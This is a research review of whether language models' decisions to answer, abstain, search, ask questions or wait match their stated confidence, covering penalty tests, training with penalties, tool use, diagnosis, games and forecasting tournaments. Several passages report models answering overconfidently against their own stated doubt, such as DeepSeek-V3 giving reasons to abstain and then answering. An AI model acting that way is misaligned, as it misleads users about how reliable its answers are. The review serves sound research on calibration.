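When a model can decline a question, choosing to answer is a bet that its answer is right, so a test needs no market price or forecast. An experimenter tells the model the penalty for a wrong answer, then raises the penalty and counts how often the model declines to answer, or abstains.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's credence in its answer is *c*, answering has an expected score of

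c − (1 − c)L = (1 + L)c − L

which is positive only when *c* is above L/(1 + L). The table shows how this threshold rises with the penalty, and what a model would score on average by answering questions that it gets right 90% of the time.

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only above | Average score at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −0.1 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −9.1 |

A model that is 99.9% sure should answer in all three rows. Answering just as often when the penalty rises therefore counts against a model only if it also reports some doubt.

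### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test called RiskEval, in which ten models faced penalties of 0.1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models, all from 2025, included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). The prompt stated the scoring rule and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply, but never mentioned the threshold.

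The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, as should be the case for a credence, but how often they abstained hardly changed either. On the harder questions, they kept answering even when the penalty was too high for their stated confidence to justify it. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match the threshold rule, given the model's stated confidence. Normalized regret measures how far off the mismatched decisions were. If a model answers with a confidence *c* below the threshold τ, it expects to lose

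L − (1 + L)c = (1 + L)(τ − c)

points compared with abstaining. Dividing by 1 + L leaves τ − *c*, the distance between the confidence and the threshold. A needless abstention has a regret of *c* − τ, and a decision that follows the rule has a regret of zero.

The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + L, and a model that never answered would score 0. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence.

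| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Score | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
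| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-4.1-mini followed the rule only 15% of the time, yet its regret was small. Both can be true of a model that often falls slightly short of the threshold. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and never abstains, its confidence is 0.009 below the threshold at a penalty of 10 and 0.090 below it at a penalty of 100. Every decision breaks the rule, so its policy consistency is zero, but its average regret is only 0.05.

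Dividing a model's regret by its share of mismatched decisions gives the size of a typical mismatch, about 7 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 46 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano followed the rule slightly more often, but its departures are much harder to explain as small errors near the threshold. A model with small regret can still have large losses, because the calculation assumes the model's stated confidence is accurate. GPT-4.1-mini had a calibration error of 84 points on these questions and the second-lowest score of the ten models.

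Applying the rule from outside improved all ten scores on Humanity's Last Exam, by 0.31 to 0.69. This is limited evidence that the confidence reports are useful, because every model would have scored higher still by never answering. The results on GPQA Diamond, averaged over all penalties, are more convincing, since the rule raised every score and nine of the ten ended above zero.

On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-5-nano scored better by answering than it would have by following the rule based on its stated confidence. At high penalties, its stated confidence averaged 81%, low enough that the rule called for abstaining on nearly every question. The model answered anyway and scored 0.005, compared with 0.002 under the rule, because it was right far more often than its stated confidence implied.

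### Scoring confidence at every threshold

The value of a confidence report depends on the penalty, and a developer may not know what an error will cost a particular user. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average over every possible threshold. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines a user with threshold *t* who accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence *s* is at least *t*. A right answer is worth 1 to this user and a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), the penalty that makes *t* the correct threshold. Averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a score of *s* for a right answer and

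s + ln(1 − s)

for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.90 if it is right and −1.40 if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest when *s* equals *p*. The score is therefore proper.

All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06, about what a model with that accuracy would score if it always claimed 99.9% confidence. As *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out, a single wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the score.

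For the Behavioral Alignment Score, the model gives only an answer and a confidence, and an imaginary user makes all the decisions. A model could therefore score well and still answer every question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100.

### An explicit option to abstain

The RiskEval prompt included the instruction "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged models from abstaining. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) made abstaining a clearer option. Their prompts listed "I don't know" as a possible answer and, when there was a penalty for errors, included an instruction to maximize expected reward. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100.

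On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained in about 70,000 answers, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model that gets only 6% wrong averages −5.06 points per question if it answers everything. Some models did abstain more as the penalty rose on GPQA's harder science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of them with no penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. These rates are still low, given that the eleven models' accuracy on GPQA was only 24% to 74% and a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

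In one case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for two people's total salary after a raise. It wrote that the question was ambiguous, that a wrong answer would lose 5 points, and that "I don't know" was the safest reply. Then it answered 99,076.92, which the graders marked wrong. The question may have been flawed, since that figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a defensible reading, but the model still answered after giving reasons to abstain.

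Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models on multiple-choice mathematics questions with the correct option removed. Choosing any remaining option lost a point, and abstaining carried no penalty. On questions that each model had reliably solved when the correct option was present, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time.

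Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 made little difference to the six models that received all three penalties. This is weak evidence about whether they respond to stakes, because a model that realizes no option is right should abstain at any penalty. The wording of the instruction had a larger effect. Warning Gemini 3.0 Flash that there might be no valid option cut its rate of wrong choices from 31% to 9%.

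### Stating the penalty in ordinary tests

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds this scoring in four of the most widely used tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the instructions.

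Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They show that a penalty of L for a mistake is equivalent to giving a credit of L/(1 + L) for abstaining and nothing for a mistake. A penalty of 3 becomes 75% credit for abstaining, and in either form the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In the second form, the credit equals the threshold, so the model doesn't have to derive it.

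Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains, so it scores higher when errors carry a stated penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also tried stated rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* recounts that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, an adjustment RiskEval did not find in its smaller models. But the four models still abstained too little, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would have scored better by never answering.

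A model can abstain more often without following the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave twelve versions of small open models the same kind of rule, with and without a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which they abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
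| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of formatting raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while raising the threshold barely changed it. An evaluator who tested only one threshold, with that line included, could have wrongly concluded that these models were very cautious.

### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues also used the penalty in training, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The model gains 1 for a right answer, loses L for a wrong one and gets 0 for "I don't know". They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, each with a different value of L.

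| Training penalty | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

With a 10-point deduction for each error, the copy trained with no penalty averages −0.26 points per question and the copy trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.35. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, copies of a smaller model trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%).

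However, each copy learned a single level of caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties and stated the current penalty in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points between the separate copies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a model of this kind generally has to be retrained to adapt to a different penalty for errors. Training can therefore teach a model to abstain sensibly without giving it a way to combine its confidence with a new penalty.

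Training with penalties for wrong answers sometimes fails to teach a model to abstain selectively. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems, when it initially solved 70% of them. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem, abstaining becomes worthwhile at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At penalties below this threshold, the model answered nearly everything. At four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts, so it behaved as if it had one credence for the whole test.

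In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient…*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identify another problem with a common training method that compares several attempts at each question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. Suppose seven attempts abstain and one answers. After rescaling, a right answer and a wrong answer have equally large but opposite effects on the model, whatever the original penalty was. The model then learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the penalty was meant to teach a threshold of 90%. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to report its confidence under a proper scoring rule and applying the threshold outside the model.

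*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches in Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining, and changes to that training brought no consistent gains at thresholds absent from training. The second used a separately trained selector to judge each answer and decide whether to release it. The selector did better than a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence. On trivia questions, it released 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while the filter released 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored worse than never answering.

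### Why the stated penalty has so little effect

The simplest explanation is that models have a habit of answering, which both tests and training reward. The habit can return even after training against it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a version of OLMo 3 trained to abstain according to stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 90%.

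But habit doesn't explain why the threshold still had no effect after the prompt made abstaining common. Larger models also aren't always reluctant to abstain. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues that the same paper cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

A model may also fail to work out or apply the threshold. RiskEval required models to calculate it, but the small open models did not respond to the threshold even when the prompt stated it. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to it when the prompt also gave the probability that an answer was right. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points. Their difficulty seems to be in using their own confidence.

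GPT-5.4 followed the stated costs closely in the emergency-care study, which is further evidence that a strong model can turn costs into a threshold. But it was choosing between two recommendations, neither of which required it to withhold an answer.

If a model doubts that the points count, even a weak habit of answering could outweigh the penalty. At a penalty of 100 and a credence of 50%, answering has an expected score of −49.5. A model that fully believed in the points would have to value answering itself at about 50 points to answer. A model that gave the points a 1% chance of counting would have to value it at only about half a point. Neither RiskEval nor the eleven-model study varied how believable the penalty was, so their results can't separate distrust of the points from a very strong habit.

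The remaining possibility is that stated confidence doesn't guide the decision to answer. The small open models showed only a weak connection between the two, answering just 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Some of their choices don't fit any fixed credence. On 32% to 54% of questions, depending on the version, OLMo 3 declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one.

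The same models had useful information about whether their answers were right. The researcher asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was right, read the token probabilities, and adjusted them to match observed accuracy. If the models had answered only when the adjusted probability exceeded 50%, they would have answered 46% of questions, with 71% accuracy. When they made their own decisions at that threshold, with the line about abstaining in the prompt, they answered only 7%. But the adjustment didn't always work on new material. When the researcher fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the models did worse at a 75% threshold than they had by abstaining on nearly everything.

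## Whether uncertain models look for information

A model that is uncertain about its answer can sometimes look for more information instead of declining to answer, for example by searching the web, asking the user what they meant, or waiting for another test result. These options usually take time or money, or try the user's patience, so choosing one is some evidence of how uncertain the model is.

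### When a search is worth its cost

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of information as the best expected result an agent can get with the information minus the best it can get without it. This definition assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a search that always finds the right answer costs 0.1. If the model's credence in its answer is *c*, answering immediately has an expected score of

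c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

and searching first earns 0.9. The model should therefore search whenever its credence is below 0.95. Before subtracting the cost, the search is worth 2(1 − *c*), which is 0.6 at a credence of 0.7 and only 0.02 at 0.99.

If a wrong answer loses L points and searching deducts *k* points, the model should search only when its confidence is below 1 − *k*/(1 + L). Raising the penalty to 10 in the example raises this threshold from 0.95 to about 0.99. A less reliable search lowers the threshold. With the original penalty of 1, a model that adopts whatever it finds, and finds the right answer 90% of the time, should search only below 0.85. Information that can't change the decision has no value, however uncertain the agent is. For example, a doctor who would give the same treatment whatever a scan showed has no reason to order the scan.

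Searching can show that a model is uncertain without anyone asking it for a number. An experimenter could measure a credence by varying the price of a search. A model that will pay 0.6 for the perfect search, but no more, is acting on a credence of 0.7. Most experiments don't state a price, however. A model that doesn't search may be confident, but it may also assume that the price is high, distrust the tool, or rarely use tools at all.

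### Habits, cues and instructions

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from November 2025, after their training data ended, and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. When it didn't search, it usually chose "not enough information to answer", so it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer but still didn't look for it.

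The wording of the questions explains some of the good results. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but only one of the general questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1 on whether they searched when they needed to. GPT-5 mini and Grok scored about 0.84 on news questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. The models also had different instructions, because a coding error kept GPT-5 mini from receiving the prompt that told models to search only for current information or obscure facts.

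The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it tested only whether models searched when they should have. A model could do well by looking for dates.

### Comparing confidence with searches

Pal and colleagues, who also ran the 2025 betting experiment, gave seven models 400 trivia questions from TriviaQA and recorded each model's stated probability and token probability that its answer was right. In a new conversation, they asked each question again, offered a search tool that "will give you reliably correct answers", and told the model to use it only if it was unsure.

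If a search always returns the right answer and has no stated penalty, a model benefits from searching whenever its credence in its own answer is below 1. The models' only reason not to search was the instruction, and each could interpret "unsure" differently. Pal and colleagues therefore used a measure that doesn't assume a threshold. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A model would score 1 if it searched less often in each successively more confident group.

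The correlations were mostly positive but well below 1. They were close to zero for Mistral Small's stated probabilities and for Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities. The correlation is only a rough test of agreement, because with ten groups, unrelated quantities would often produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. It also doesn't reflect the size of the change, so a model that searched on 2% of questions in its least confident group and slightly fewer in each more confident group would score 1.

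Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked seven models whether they needed help with a question, then checked in a separate run whether they called a tool. They also ran every question without the tool and with the model required to use it, to find out whether the tool would have helped. The table gives factual accuracy scores for four of the models when they described people, places and other subjects from real chat logs.

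| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Model decides | Best possible | Searches when deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 100% |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so their choices don't show how confident they were on particular questions. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched on the questions where it had asked for help. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched on questions where it had said it needed none.

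That comparison tests agreement, but a mismatch isn't always a mistake. When GPT-OSS-120B's unaided answer was highly accurate, forcing it to search made the answer worse 32% of the time. A model that doubts its answer but trusts the search even less should answer without searching. The gap between the "model decides" and "best possible" columns tests whether the model searched when it would help. The best possible score comes from choosing after seeing both answers, so a model that must decide beforehand can't count on reaching it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar standard. It reports that models averaged 0.620 searches, when 0.364 would have been enough had each stopped as soon as it had the right answer.

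### Whether models know when they need a tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a model as needing a tool on a question if it got the question wrong at least once in ten unaided attempts. They then offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the models used the tool.

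| Model | Arithmetic, needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the models used the tool more often when they needed it. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which used the calculator less often on the problems it couldn't reliably solve. Cheng and colleagues count 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic decisions as mismatches, including every unnecessary use of the calculator. Unnecessary uses are easier to justify than failures to use it when needed, because the experiment didn't penalize using the calculator and even a model that was 99% sure had a reason to use it.

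They also trained a probe to predict whether a model needed the tool. It was right in most cases where the model's action didn't match its need, often with near certainty. When the researchers used the probe to decide whether to call the tool, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%. They conclude that the models often know they need a tool but fail to act on it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the correct labels, which gave it an advantage over a model that had never seen them. Their result establishes that a model's internal activity contains information about what it can solve, but not that the model has a belief and ignores it.

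Training can make a model's searches follow its uncertainty more closely. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes a model trained to search when its own conclusions are unreliable, and it searched more often as its measured uncertainty rose. Researchers who compare confidence with search behavior should record confidence before the search, because searching can change it. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5's calibration error was 0.10 without web search and 0.17 with it, and search generally raised the models' stated confidence without making it better calibrated.

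### When a user objects

A user's objection is unrequested information, and a model's response to it should depend on the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to an objection if its answer is wrong and 20% if it is right. An objection then divides the odds that the answer is right by four. A credence of 90% falls to about 69%, so the model should keep its answer, while a credence of 70% falls to about 37%, so it should reconsider.

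Pal and colleagues tested whether models kept their more confident answers when a user challenged them with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". The two GPT models did best. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank correlation between confidence and keeping its answer averaged only 0.44. On graduate-level science questions the correlation was −0.17, so the model was slightly more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

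The result can depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when Pal and colleagues used token probabilities and 0.64 when they used the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with its original one. The challenge and the model were the same, but a researcher using only token probabilities would have concluded that Llama acted against its beliefs, and one using only repeated answers that it acted on them fairly well.

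### Clarifying questions

A model can also look for information by asking for clarification. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026), a model saw three grids of colored squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Middle square is dark purple", and had to pick the right grid. The researchers asked five times and measured the model's confidence as the share of answers that agreed. In a separate run, they told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

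The table compares all rounds with those where the model asked a question. Accuracy and confidence come from the original run, in which the model had to choose a grid.

| Model | Asked a question | Accuracy, all rounds | Accuracy, rounds with a question | Confidence, all rounds | Confidence, rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 91% | 71% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24% | 77% | 78% | 91% | 87% |

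Both models were slightly less confident on the rounds where they later asked a question. Those rounds were also much harder for GPT-5-mini, so its questions were a sign of difficulty that largely didn't show up in its repeated answers. Five answers measure confidence only coarsely, because a model that picks one grid 80% of the time will give the same answer five times in a row about a third of the time and so appear completely confident. Qwen's accuracy was unrelated to whether it asked in this set of rounds, although on the full dataset it was less accurate where it asked. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, even though it was right only 53% of the time.

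Asking questions did not improve the larger Qwen's accuracy, which fell from 78% to 74% on the rounds where it asked. One of the researchers judged 42% of its 116 questions relevant to the task, answered those, and reworded the description in reply to the rest. Qwen may have asked because the prompt mentioned asking, without having identified what information it needed.

### Waiting and ordering tests in diagnosis

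Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models 1,050 medical cases, one observation at a time. After each observation, the model either waited for the next or submitted one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. The researchers measured the token probability of each diagnosis in a copy of the conversation, so the measurement couldn't affect the decision. Three other AI models had agreed on the earliest point in each case at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one.

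Qwen3-8B submitted before that point in 99% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25%. Turning on reasoning raised the rate to between 94% and 99.7% in all seven models tested with it. Accuracy fell in six of them, including Qwen3.8-27B, where it dropped from 73% to 37%.

These figures measure whether models waited for enough evidence. They don't establish that a model acted against its beliefs, because a model that is wrongly certain has no reason to wait. Qwen3-8B was badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 65 percentage points even without reasoning. Waiting too long doesn't establish this either. When the evidence became sufficient, the models still working on a case gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86, and even an agent that is 86% sure should wait for another observation if waiting carries no penalty.

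Feng and colleagues came closer to testing agreement when they reordered the early observations, which changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons. Some models reached the point of sufficient evidence in both orders with nearly identical probabilities for the ten diagnoses, but their outcomes still often differed. If those probabilities guided the decision, the outcomes should have been more alike. Some of the difference may be general instability, since repeating an observation and adding an irrelevant sentence changed the next response in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

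In that study, the model couldn't choose what it learned next. Choosing a test is more demanding because the model has to anticipate how each possible result would change its beliefs. ACTMED, the method in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), does this calculation outside the language model. It has the model generate possible test results, calculates how much each test should change the probability of disease, and stops when no remaining test is likely to matter. The procedure ensures that the choice of tests agrees with the estimated probabilities, so this agreement isn't evidence that the model would choose the same tests itself.

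*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports disease probabilities before and after the tests that a clinical decision model ordered. In one example, a chest scan raised the probability of a blood clot in the lungs from 0.45 to 0.96. This large change shows that the scan was informative. To test whether the model's choice of tests agrees with its probabilities, researchers would also have to calculate how useful the other available tests would be according to those probabilities.

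### Wrong beliefs and wrong moves in a grid

In longer tasks, a model can act badly because it has a false belief or because it fails to act on a true one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) tries to separate these causes in a game where gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

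They then split the expected loss from a move into the value of the missing information and the belief-action gap, which is the loss from choosing a worse move given the agent's own belief. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that going left is worth 1 and going right 0, and a 40% chance of the reverse. If it knew which was true, it could always get 1. Without knowing, it gets 0.6 on average by going left and 0.4 by going right. An agent that goes right therefore loses 0.6 on average compared with perfect knowledge. Of this, 0.4 is the value of the missing information and 0.2 is the belief-action gap.

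Across 3,194 decisions, reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.681 to 0.582. The belief-action gap fell by twice as much, but the value of the missing information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the drop in average loss reflects only about half of the improvement in agreement between beliefs and actions.

This tests agreement directly, but it relies on uncertain estimates of both the model's values and its beliefs. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values. The full grid was also visible in every prompt, so the uncertainty in the decoded beliefs may come partly from the probe rather than the model.

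Some failures don't depend on those estimates. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. In the decisions where the researchers tracked its reports during reasoning, its preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of six reports about its surroundings switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes, so most of them had no visible connection with a corrected belief.

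### High confidence in hidden-information chess

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested models in a version of chess where each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which of its opponent's pieces was royal. Joshi could later check these probabilities against the game's record.

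Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. Four other configurations did better, though on few captures.

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

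Flash-Lite's accuracy was very poor in the 1-in-62 result, where a calibrated model would have been right at least 31 times. But its captures were consistent with its stated probabilities. If it really considered a piece probably royal, taking that piece was an excellent move. Its mistake was being confident at all, since the location may have been impossible to work out. Joshi found no evidence that any predictor tested, even one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess once a transfer was possible.

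Joshi separately checked whether Flash-Lite's captures matched its stated suspicions, using 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two possible royal pieces. In 24 of them, or 26%, it captured one of the pieces it had named, about the same as the 29% expected by chance. This is weak evidence of a belief-action gap, because players often capture pieces for ordinary tactical reasons. In one game, the model gave two pieces 70% and 20% chances of being royal, captured a third for tactical reasons, and won because that piece was royal. A stricter test would count the turns on which the model could safely have captured its leading suspect but chose another move.

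## Scoring models in live forecasting tournaments

Joshi could check the models' probabilities against a record from the chess program. For real-world events, researchers get such a record by asking about the future and waiting for the outcome. These questions also suit a test of credences because no model can have memorized the answers. A model trained on news about a past election may have memorized who won. It will then give a probability near 0 or 1 and bet accordingly, and the agreement between its probability and its bet shows only that it memorized the result.

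Testing models on past events while hiding the outcomes is a poor substitute for live forecasting. In a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to answer as if an outcome were unknown. Metaculus also warns that search engines can return misdated articles that reveal the outcome. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that avoids both problems by using only questions still open when forecasters submit their answers.

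### Questions and human baselines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public ranking. Its questions all have yes-or-no answers. Half come from templates filled with data series, such as stock prices or counts of armed conflicts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Developers may enter systems that search the web or combine several models. The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

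Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a program with three parts: a ranking of major models that all receive the same prompt, tournaments in which developers' bots compete for a share of $175,000 a year, and forecasts from professionals whom Metaculus picks for their track records.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Half from data series, half from markets and forecasting sites | Selected and written by Metaculus |
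| Answers | Yes or no | Yes or no, a number, or one of several options |
| Score | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Peer score |
| Human baseline | Superforecasters' forecasts from 2024 | Ten professionals answering some of the same questions |

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released a question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer. The professional forecasters had three days for each of their questions and could discuss them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. To compare the two groups, Metaculus ranked the bots on questions the professionals hadn't answered and put the top ten in a team, so that getting lucky on the questions both groups answered couldn't help a bot join. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

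### Peer scores

A peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others'. If there are *n* forecasters and p_i is the probability that forecaster *i* gave to what happened, that forecaster's peer score is

100 × Σ (ln p_i − ln p_j) / (n − 1)

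summed over all the other forecasters *j*. The table shows the scores for three people forecasting whether a bill will pass.

| Forecaster | Probability that it passes | Score if it passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 49.0 | −89.6 |
| Ben | 60% | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Carla | 40% | −54.9 | 75.2 |

Peer scores on each question add up to zero. Ana can't change the others' log scores, so she gets the best expected peer score by getting the best expected log score, which she does by reporting her real credence. Peer scores are therefore proper. They also adjust for difficulty, because a surprising outcome lowers everyone's log score and peer scores depend only on the differences between log scores. But the same forecast scores lower against stronger rivals, so a bot's peer scores from two tournaments aren't directly comparable.

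For two teams, the formula reduces to 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1 means they gave it about 69%.

### From a clear gap to near parity

Metaculus has compared a team of bots with a team of professionals six times.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead |
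|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

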